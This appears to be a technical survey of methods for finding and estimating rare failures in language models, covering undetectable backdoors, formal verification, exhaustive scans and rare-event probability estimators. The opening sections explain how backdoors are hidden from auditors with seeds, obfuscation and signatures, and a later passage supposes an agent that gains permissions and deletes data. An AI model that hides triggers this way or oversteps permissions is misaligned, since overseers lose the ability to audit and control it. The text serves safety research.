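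*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to a much wider class of models. It uses a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short seed into a longer string that looks random. Roughly, the network stores a string and checks whether part of the input is a seed that generates it. If the attacker made the string from a seed, that seed opens the backdoor. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no seed generates it and the check never passes. No efficient test can distinguish the two cases, so an auditor can't tell whether a counterexample exists. Obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does, hides the check. A digital signature prevents people who have seen the seed from reusing it on new inputs.

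The guarantee applies when the clean model would also have been obfuscated, but developers don't normally obfuscate the models they release. For a language model, the attacker also has to fit the secret into a prompt, but the prompt can still look ordinary. For example, choosing between two synonyms at 256 places in a long document can encode 256 bits.

### Does ordinary training produce such triggers?

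People designed the signature check and the MD5 network to resist search. Training adjusts weights gradually by following a slope, and a check that rejects every near miss provides hardly any slope to follow. Ordinary training on poisoned examples would therefore probably produce a much less exact check.

The evidence so far suggests that inputs other than the exact trigger can often activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In a version of Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. A tester could find the vertical bar by trying each of the model's 262,144 tokens once, whereas a search for the full trigger would have to cover about 10^27 strings of five tokens. Some other models responded less readily to partial triggers. *Defense Against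 LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words different from those used in training also activated backdoors in Llama and Qwen models. In Jane Street's warm-up model, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but mentioning pi often worked.

Backdoors can also affect a model's behavior when the trigger is absent. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. Given this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, more than it had caught from the weights, and 41 of the 48 with adapters. A signature check would leave no such trace, because it doesn't change the output on any input without a valid signature.

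But nearly all of these backdoors came from standard recipes, and few of the attackers tried to avoid detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger more exact, as adversarial training sometimes did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method, but Haselhorst and colleagues had one train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. This couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but it was only one kind of evasion. An attacker who edits weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, doesn't have to rely on training to find the backdoor's mechanism.

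A trigger can also be out of a tester's reach without any cryptography. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to a particular company's systems, an outside tester may be unable to reproduce that situation convincingly. Even if the trigger were simple and easy to learn from examples, a search limited to a chat window would miss it.

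## How far does each method scale to large language models?

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens makes its shortest inputs easy to count and its longer ones hopeless to try:

| Tokens in the input | Possible inputs | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 42 minutes |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 200,000 years |
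| 20 | 10^94 | 3 × 10^80 years |

Newer models often have larger vocabularies. The Gemma model with 262,144 tokens has about 69 billion two-token inputs, 27 times as many as GPT-2.

The difficulty also depends on how the inputs are spread out, not just on how many there are. If every pixel of a digit image can move one step up or down, there are about 10^374 possible images, far more than the 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, yet verifiers can often prove or disprove a property for all those images in seconds. A single bound can cover them all because they lie in one small box, where the network behaves in nearly the same way throughout. Texts are scattered points, so a box large enough to hold many different texts also holds a great deal of space between them, where the model may behave in almost any way.

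### How large are the networks that verifiers handle?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, slightly more than GPT-2's 124 million. Its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The competition's vision transformers, which are built more like language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. The designers also replaced the usual normalization step with a simpler one.

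The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. One of the competition's other benchmarks includes networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs. A verifier can cut a two-dimensional region into small squares and bound each one separately. For the same reason, a property that lets only one pixel vary can be manageable on a very large network.

The number of undecided neurons matters more. Suppose a ReLU is always on in the region, so that it outputs its input z. For any constant c, we can replace it with two ReLUs:

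$$z = c + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - z)$$

The network still computes exactly the same function. But if c lies inside the range of z, both new ReLUs can be on or off, and the verifier may have to split on them. The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark similarly makes old problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones.

Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons, usually at the expense of accuracy. The timeouts on Kaulen's six easy-to-verify image classifiers, which came to 4.99% of all checks, show how much this matters. Four of the six networks classify small photographs:

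| Largest change per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 255) | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 6.58% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 14.33% |
| 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 1.34% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 1.32% |

The region four times as wide caused far fewer timeouts, although we might expect it to cause more. The networks in the last two rows were trained for the larger changes, which presumably made more of their neurons stable. They also misclassify over 40% of ordinary images, and a comparable loss of ability would be unacceptable in a chatbot.

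Language models are hard to search completely because they have so many neurons. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 nonlinear neurons each, and every token passes through all of them, so a text of 100 tokens involves about 3.7 million neuron states. Tjeng and colleagues' solver slowed down sharply with just a few hundred undecided ReLUs. GPT-2's neurons also use a smooth curve instead of a ReLU, so splitting a neuron into cases doesn't make it exactly linear.

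### Why attention makes bounds loose

Attention, which lets each token draw information from other tokens, is another source of difficulty in transformers. Each attention head scores how relevant every token is, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

The scores come from multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, which never happens in a plain ReLU network. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products because it treats the two factors as unrelated. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, then x times x is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

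Softmax causes a similar loss. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Attention weights add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The intervals alone leave out this constraint, so they allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

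Many verifiers reduce these losses with zonotopes, which describe each number as a center plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. If two activations are 3 + 2a and 1 + 2a, their difference is exactly 2, whereas intervals would put it between −2 and 6. Ordinary zonotopes still can't represent softmax precisely, as Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*. More expressive versions can, but computing bounds from them has required mixed-integer solvers, whose running time grows exponentially. Winninger and colleagues try to replace those solvers with a different kind of optimization.

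Zhang and colleagues use zonotopes that allow products of the shared variables, and add the rule that attention weights sum to 1. They tested whether small input changes could alter which token an attention head weights most. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method certified that they could not. The "ceiling" is the percentage in which neither random sampling nor PGD found an input change that altered the top-weighted token, so no correct method could score higher.

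| Model and layer | Zhang and colleagues | CROWN | Intervals | Ceiling | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 | 72.7 | about 5 |
| GPT-2, second layer | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 78.1 | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 90.9 | about 2,700 |

CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than intervals, but it did worse on all three because its straight-line approximations of softmax become extremely loose. The new method comes close to the ceiling in the first layer but falls 30 points short of it in the second, and GPT-2 has 12 layers.

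The results in the last column are just as discouraging. GPT-2 medium has 355 million weights, nearly three times as many as GPT-2, but the calculation took about 120 times as long, even though the permitted changes were half as large. The inputs in these second-layer tests were only eight tokens long.

Longer inputs also need much more memory. An exact record of how each activation depends on each input number takes one coefficient for every pair. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so eight tokens give 6,144 numbers and about 38 million pairs, or roughly 150 megabytes. GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens gives about 600 billion pairs, or 2.5 terabytes, for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues save space by keeping only the 128 most important directions of change and bounding the rest more crudely. This approximation is the main reason for the gap in the second layer.

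*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit on verification, because standard programs keep the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. The paper adapts two techniques for spreading the training of large models over many GPUs. This raises the memory limit but doesn't tighten the bounds.

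Better bounds may help more in deeper networks. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) verified many cases that existing methods could not, and the advantage of its bounds grew with the number of layers. ZonoGPT (2026), a way of representing sets of activations, comes from the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT, who describe it as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

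### What have the largest proofs established?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2's most likely next token would stay the same under small changes to the input. For 45 of 50 inputs, their method certified that none of the next 19 candidates could become more likely than the top token, taking about 18 seconds per input. When they included the whole vocabulary, the number fell to 20 inputs, because they had only crude bounds for the other 50,237 tokens.

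The method approximates GPT-2 by a simpler function and has to add a margin for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety, so the certificate isn't strictly a proof. They also have a formula for a guaranteed margin, but that margin is looser. In 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, random sampling and PGD found no counterexample to a certificate.

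The result is also limited by the small size of the region. Each number in a token's embedding could change by at most 0.002, which is between 3% and 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. The region therefore contains only one real text, the original, and running GPT-2 once on it would have shown as much about the model's behavior on real text. The certificate shows that the prediction is stable against tiny numerical changes, but it doesn't cover an attacker who types different words.

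Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from regions of embedding space that contain other texts. For each word, the region includes the embeddings of its synonyms and every point between them. If a sentence has 20 words with five choices each, the region covers about 10^14 sentences without listing them. But the bounds become too loose to be useful after several attention layers, and Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

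Ladner and Althoff verify a language model one component at a time. Researchers often interpret a model through a replacement network, which imitates part of the model with features that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff bound how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's for any input within a region. They did this for GPT-2 and for larger models, including Llama 3.2 with a billion weights. They built the region at each layer by running sample sentences through the model and enclosing the results, so a sentence they didn't sample might fall outside it, where the bound isn't guaranteed to hold.

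To turn such results into a proof about the whole model, a verifier would have to show that every output of one block of layers falls within the region it has checked for the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, the regions that could be verified were about five times too small. Duong et al. divide other networks this way in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Their method solved nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers in a test with seven networks and 140 properties. Dividing the network saves memory, but each boundary region has to be large enough to contain every possible output of one block and small enough for the next block to pass verification.

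A region can also be so large that the property is false, in which case no verifier can prove it. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of Ladner and Althoff's tests. Many of those changes are probably harmless, since a sentence can have several good continuations. Proving something more useful, such as that a reply contains no dangerous instructions, would require a mathematical definition of "dangerous instructions" and much better bounds.

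Some methods handle real edits to text, but only in tiny models. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) verifies robustness to arbitrary edits, including ones that change the length of the text. The method relies on the equivalence between a one-layer decoder-only transformer and a two-layer RNN.

### Trying every small change

Exhaustive search becomes possible again if we ask a narrower question. A tester can put each token in the vocabulary into the same place in a prompt and record the result of each run. On GPT-2, this takes 50,257 runs. This scan would find any one-token trigger that works in that place, and any token that the model handles badly because the token rarely appeared in training. The tester would not have to guess what the token looks like.

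Testing every one-token replacement in a 20-token prompt takes about a million runs, as many as the largest of the brute-force tests on GPT-2. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. Testing every pair of replacements in the same prompt would take about 480 billion runs, because there are 190 pairs of positions and 2.5 billion ways to fill each pair.

The scan can be a complete proof for its small region of prompts if the tester looks only at the next token, but sampling one full reply to each prompt can't rule out failures that appear in only some replies.

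### Searching the replies to one prompt

We can also fix the prompt and search the replies. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this with a version of branch and bound that needs only the model's next-token probabilities. It treats the possible replies as a tree, in which each branch adds a token, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the most probable piece of text that is still unresolved. At the start, this is the empty reply, with probability 1.
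2. If the text is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all these continuations to the tree.
3. If the text is a finished reply, have the judge pass or fail it.

At any moment, the model's total probability of failure lies between two limits:

$$\sum_{\text{failed}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \sum_{\text{failed}} \mu(s) + \sum_{\text{unresolved}} \mu(s),$$

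where μ(s) is the probability that the model writes the text s. For example, suppose the search has passed replies with a total probability of 0.90 and failed replies with a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unresolved, so the failure probability is between 0.04 and 0.10.

Ordinary sampling wastes runs on repetition. If one reply has a probability of 0.5, a thousand samples will include it about 500 times, while BEAVER examines it once. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that always choosing the most probable text is the best possible order for resolving every text with a probability above some threshold ε. At any given length, the probabilities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε texts can exceed ε. If replies have at most L tokens, the search therefore needs at most about L/ε runs, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.001 and L = 100.

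The researchers tested BEAVER on five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, on tasks involving leaked private information, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable reply was below a chosen threshold. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget. The researchers also applied it to a random sample of prompts and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of their adversarial system prompts were risky for every model and task.

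BEAVER can handle a model over 500 times the size of GPT-2 because it runs the model on actual text and doesn't have to bound what happens inside the network. However, each result covers only one prompt and depends on a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same reply.

It also works much better on short replies. If every reply has 100 tokens and the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at each step, the most likely reply has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. With ε = 0.001, every text falls below the limit within 66 tokens, so the search stops without finishing a single reply. The failure probability could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the unresolved texts together cover everything the model might write.

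Some properties allow a way around this. If a forbidden word counts as a failure whatever follows, the search can mark the text as a failure as soon as the word appears. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sample the reasoning and search only the answers that could follow it. The limits are then exact for each sampled piece of reasoning, but the search can still miss a failure that depends on unusual reasoning.

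### Proofs that use knowledge of the model

Another way to reduce the work is to base the proof on how the model does its task. Suppose a small transformer with one attention layer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. But because the model has only one attention layer, the attention score that the last number gives to each number in the input depends only on those two numbers and their positions. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, so a table of about 16,000 scores covers all four positions. If larger numbers always get much more attention, a proof can use the table to bound the model's worst error without running all 17 million inputs.

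*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Zhang and colleagues describe its proof as built on hand-crafted facts about a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers.

The saving would be much greater in a large model, but so would the work of understanding it. Explanations of large models may also not hold across a whole region, and a proof can't rely on a feature being active if a synonym might turn it off. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the worst synonym they found typically left only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in one of GPT-2's replacement networks unchanged. Even after they retrained such a network to be more faithful, they could guarantee only two or three of the 20 against every change in the region.

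### What do the other searches cost?

Gradient attacks, fuzzing and learned red-teaming already work on very large models because they only have to run them. (Gradient attacks also have to run the calculation backwards.) A useful way to compare their costs is to count how many tokens of text the target model has to process. The table combines search sizes from earlier experiments with assumed text lengths:

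| Search | Assumed length | Tokens processed | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on one request: 513 runs at each of 500 steps | 100 tokens per run | 26 million | At best, one working string |
| Perez and colleagues' first set of half a million questions | 50 tokens per question and reply | 25 million | 500,000 replies to varied questions |
| One audit by Treutlein and colleagues' agent: 2,100 transcripts | 10,000 tokens per transcript | 21 million | 2,100 long investigations |
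| Every one-token replacement in one prompt | 20 tokens per run | 20 million | A complete answer for those replacements |

The totals are close because of the lengths we assumed, but the methods divide the work differently. GCG puts all of it into one request. Perez and colleagues' search covers many subjects but asks each question only once. An auditing agent can follow up on odd answers but tries far fewer starting points. The last search gives a proof, but it covers only texts that differ from the original by a single token.

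A typical language model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing 25 million tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 3.5 × 10^18 operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about two and a half hours. The actual time is longer when the model writes long replies, because it has to produce them one token at a time, and the attacker and judge need computation too. But the computation for each run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so attacking a model ten times as large with the same number of runs takes about ten times as much computation. That is a much smaller increase than the 120-fold jump between Zhang and colleagues' two sizes of GPT-2.

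Access to a model can matter more than computation. GCG needs the weights, which the developers of many leading models keep private. BEAVER needs the next-token probabilities, and many interfaces return only text. Without this access, outsiders can use fuzzing or learned red-teaming, or develop attacks on an open model and hope that they transfer. Li and colleagues successfully transferred prompts from Llama to Claude, but this approach can find only failures that the two models share.

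Agents are slow to test by any of these methods, because one attempt can involve hours of writing code, running programs and reading the results. Gradients are hard to compute through those programs, and the tree of possible replies quickly becomes too large to search when every action changes what the agent reads next. If each attempt takes an hour, a million attempts take 114 years on one machine, or six weeks on a thousand. Even after a million attempts, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have about a 37% chance of not appearing.

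## How can a failure's probability be estimated when testing has not shown it?

The simplest way to estimate a failure's probability is to draw random samples and count the failures, but this becomes very expensive when failures are rare. If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from n samples, as a share of p, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

To estimate a probability of 10^-6 to within 10%, we need about 10^8 samples, which would contain about 100 failures. This sample is 200 times the size of Perez and colleagues' first set, which had half a million questions. At 50 tokens per question and reply, running a 70-billion-weight model on this sample would take about three weeks on the processor from the last section. For a probability of 10^-9, the run would take 57 years.

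A smaller test reveals very little about how rare the failure is. A test of 10,000 samples will almost certainly show no failures, whether the probability is 10^-6 or 10^-12.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, then

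$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

The fraction weights each failure, so if the proposal makes an input 50 times as likely, each failure on that input counts as 1/50 of a failure.

Suppose we draw inputs to the toy network from between 0.69 and 0.71 instead of from the whole interval from 0 to 1. The network now fails 5% of the time, and each failure has a weight of 0.02, so we get the correct estimate of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Estimating the probability to within 10% takes 1,900 samples, compared with about 100,000 from the whole interval. But we could only choose this proposal because we knew where the failures were. If we had drawn from between 0.70 and 0.72, we would have missed half of them and estimated 0.0005, and we could not have detected the error from the samples.

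Yang and colleagues separate the error of an importance sampling estimate into two parts. If the true probability is μ, the proposal fails at a rate r, and we draw N samples, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

The first part shrinks as the proposal produces failures more often. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of different failures. It is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor.

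The second part can make the estimate badly wrong without any sign of it in the results. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 10^-6. The proposal produces the first in half of its samples and the second in one sample out of ten million. A run of 10,000 samples will almost always contain only the first and give an estimate of 10^-6, half the true value. About one run in a thousand will include the second, which has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.001, 500 times too high. The method is right on average, but nearly every run gives about the same answer, which is too low.

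### Searching inputs or extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton tested four estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token was the model's top choice. They then gave each estimator only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce less than one hit on average, even for the most common of the tokens chosen for the test.

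Two of the estimators use importance sampling. One chooses the token at each position separately and favors tokens that raise the target token's score according to the gradient. This misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two input tokens match. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs. It changes one token at a time with a version of GCG's gradient step and accepts or rejects each change so that high-scoring inputs come up more often in a known proportion.

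The other two estimators don't need to find a failing input. A language model chooses each token using the activations in its last layer. The estimators fit a distribution to those activations, or to the scores computed from them, and extrapolate. The better of the two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent, which isn't guaranteed by their being uncorrelated.

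Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the simpler extrapolation. Of the two, position-by-position sampling did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score s that rises as the model gets closer to failing, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which marks a failure. With L₀ below every possible score,

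$$P(\text{failure}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s \ge L_k \;\big|\; s \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

A typical version works as follows:

1. Draw N random inputs, called particles, and score them.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share, such as the top 10%, passes.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are N particles again.
4. Make small random changes to the copies so that they spread out, rejecting any change that falls below the threshold.
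5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the level of a failure, then multiply the shares together.

A probability of 10^-6 can be split into six levels, each with a probability of 0.1. In the ideal case, where the particles at each level are independent, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. The total is 54/N, so a relative error of 10% requires N = 5,400 particles per level, or 32,400 in all. That is about 3,000 times fewer than the 10^8 samples we needed before. In practice, copies of the same survivor stay similar for a while, so the method needs more particles or many more random changes.

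Webb and colleagues used splitting on image classifiers, whose inputs are easy to change slightly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to chatbots with a method called RareTrap. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses the token embeddings of a small language model, the surrogate, to turn them into a 40-token prompt. A slight change to the numbers then changes some of the tokens. The method needs only the target's replies, so it also works on private models.

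The failures they studied were replies that run on for a very long time and replies that repeat themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the replies in the last group reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.0003.$$

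This took 3,700 replies. From the same number of random prompts, we would expect only one or two such replies. Splitting would ideally be about 28 times as efficient here, but the real gain is smaller because each group grew from only 100 survivors.

### The best estimator depends on which errors cost more

Splitting can also work on a model's activations instead of its input text. Parulekar and Liu applied it to the last-layer activations of Wu and Hilton's small transformers. They rated each activation by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They also fitted a distribution to 65,536 real activations and used its gradient to guide the random changes that splitting makes.

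They compared this method with QLD and the two input searches. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no input that worked, so they estimated the probability as zero. QLD never gave an estimate of zero, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the true probability on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which of these is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with

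$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of about 94, while one 100 times too high has a loss of only 3.6. Parulekar and Liu used a family of losses in which the user chooses this imbalance and an estimate of zero gets a finite penalty. The table gives average losses for two choices (lower is better, and only figures from the same kind of loss are comparable):

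| Model | Equal penalties: splitting | Equal penalties: QLD | Underestimates cost more: splitting | Underestimates cost more: QLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting scores better than QLD, or only slightly worse, when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, but much worse when underestimates are penalized more. A developer who must not miss a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer QLD, even though its estimates are usually too high. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster.

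Even with equal penalties, the input searches had losses of 225 to 707, far worse than QLD. Wu and Hilton had found the input searches better than QLD. Much of this reversal probably comes from how the zero estimates were handled. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with something reasonable. Nobody can do that in a real audit, because the true probabilities are unknown. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code that had made QLD look worse.

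### Estimating how often one prompt fails

The remaining sampling methods fix the prompt and vary the reply. The input can't be the problem here, but a proposal has to raise the probability of failing replies one token at a time, and a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% below the original, each token has a weight of 1/0.9, and the reply has a weight of about 38,000.

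Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, uses a retrained copy of the model as the proposal. They repeatedly draw replies from the copy and train it to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty changes during training depending on how uneven the importance weights have become. Finally, they sample from the copy and reweight the results.

A yes-or-no judge can't guide this training, because at first nearly every reply gets a "no". The ideal guide would be the probability that a partial reply will end in failure, but for an empty reply that is the number being estimated. Training therefore uses a substitute score, and the judge is kept for the final count. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, for example, the score could reward the delete command. This wastes some samples on agents that try to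 delete data without having gained the permissions, but those samples don't affect the estimate. A score that leaves out some kinds of failure is worse, because the copy may almost never produce them.

They tested the method on GPT-2 and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10^-9. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. After training, 128 samples from GPT-2 were usually enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for events rarer than 10^-7. This is rough, but plain sampling would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

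Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, estimates a failure's probability without any training. It generates many replies in parallel, pauses at checkpoints, and groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to fail. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations and divides the group's total probability among them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial replies look harmless and 10 look worrying. If each group gets 500 continuations, each continuation in the worrying group has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If five of those end in failure and none from the harmless group do, the estimate is 0.0001.

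The method's estimate is right on average even with useless groups, but poor grouping wastes samples. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Their best grouping, which used the model's internal activations at first and the toxicity judge's score later, made the method 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. The method was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling with the judge's score alone, and 0.18 times as efficient with random groups. The judge's score is a poor guide early on because a story's opening usually gives little sign of what follows.

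A single run is still very noisy at this probability. The best grouping gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 runs, close to the reference value of 1.24 × 10^-5, but the standard deviation across runs was 2 × 10^-5. The reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

Weighted Ensemble has an advantage if the definition of failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs finished, which made the event several times more common. The stored samples from the best Weighted Ensemble configurations still gave estimates within 2% of the reference value. Two methods with proposals built for the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old threshold.

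*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* borrows a different method from physics. Given a measurable feature φ of the reply x, it samples from

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(x)}\, p(x).$$

With λ = −1, a reply that scores five points higher on φ than another becomes about 148 times as likely relative to it. To sample from this distribution, the method cuts a reply at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version. It combines runs with several values of λ. In the paper, the method estimates how often a model with eight million weights that writes children's stories produces ones that are very hard to read or have very low or very high probabilities. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 10^-5. They suggest that small edits to one reply seldom lead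 to a completely different way of failing.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability of each query in a small test set and use the results to predict the highest probability in a much larger set, without searching for failures. This is possible because a single run gives the probability of a specific piece of text, even if the model would write it only once in a trillion tries.

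They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions, Q(n) eventually follows

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three shapes that the distribution of a maximum can approach.

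Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and under this rule it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10^-4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10^-3.4, or one in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

They tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using generated queries that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The average error over that wider range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than one order must have been off by more than three on average.

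The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The better method depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can tilt the line.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Sampling replies takes much more computation, and it can't measure elicitation probabilities far below one in 500.

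### How far have researchers checked the estimates?

An estimate is convincing only if someone has checked the method against known probabilities of a similar size. The table gives the range checked in each work. The works measure efficiency differently, so the last column is not a strict ranking.

| Work | Models | Range checked | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 10^-9 to 10^-5 | 65,536 runs per estimate, against 4.3 billion for the true values |
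| Parulekar and Liu | The same | 10^-9 to 10^-5 | Fewer zero estimates than input search, but 3 to 7 times slower |
| Eshra and colleagues | 10 open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Four estimates for open models | At most about 28 times for the Claude example |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2, Gemma 2 (2.6 billion weights) | Down to 10^-9 | Over 800 times for the rarest token events |
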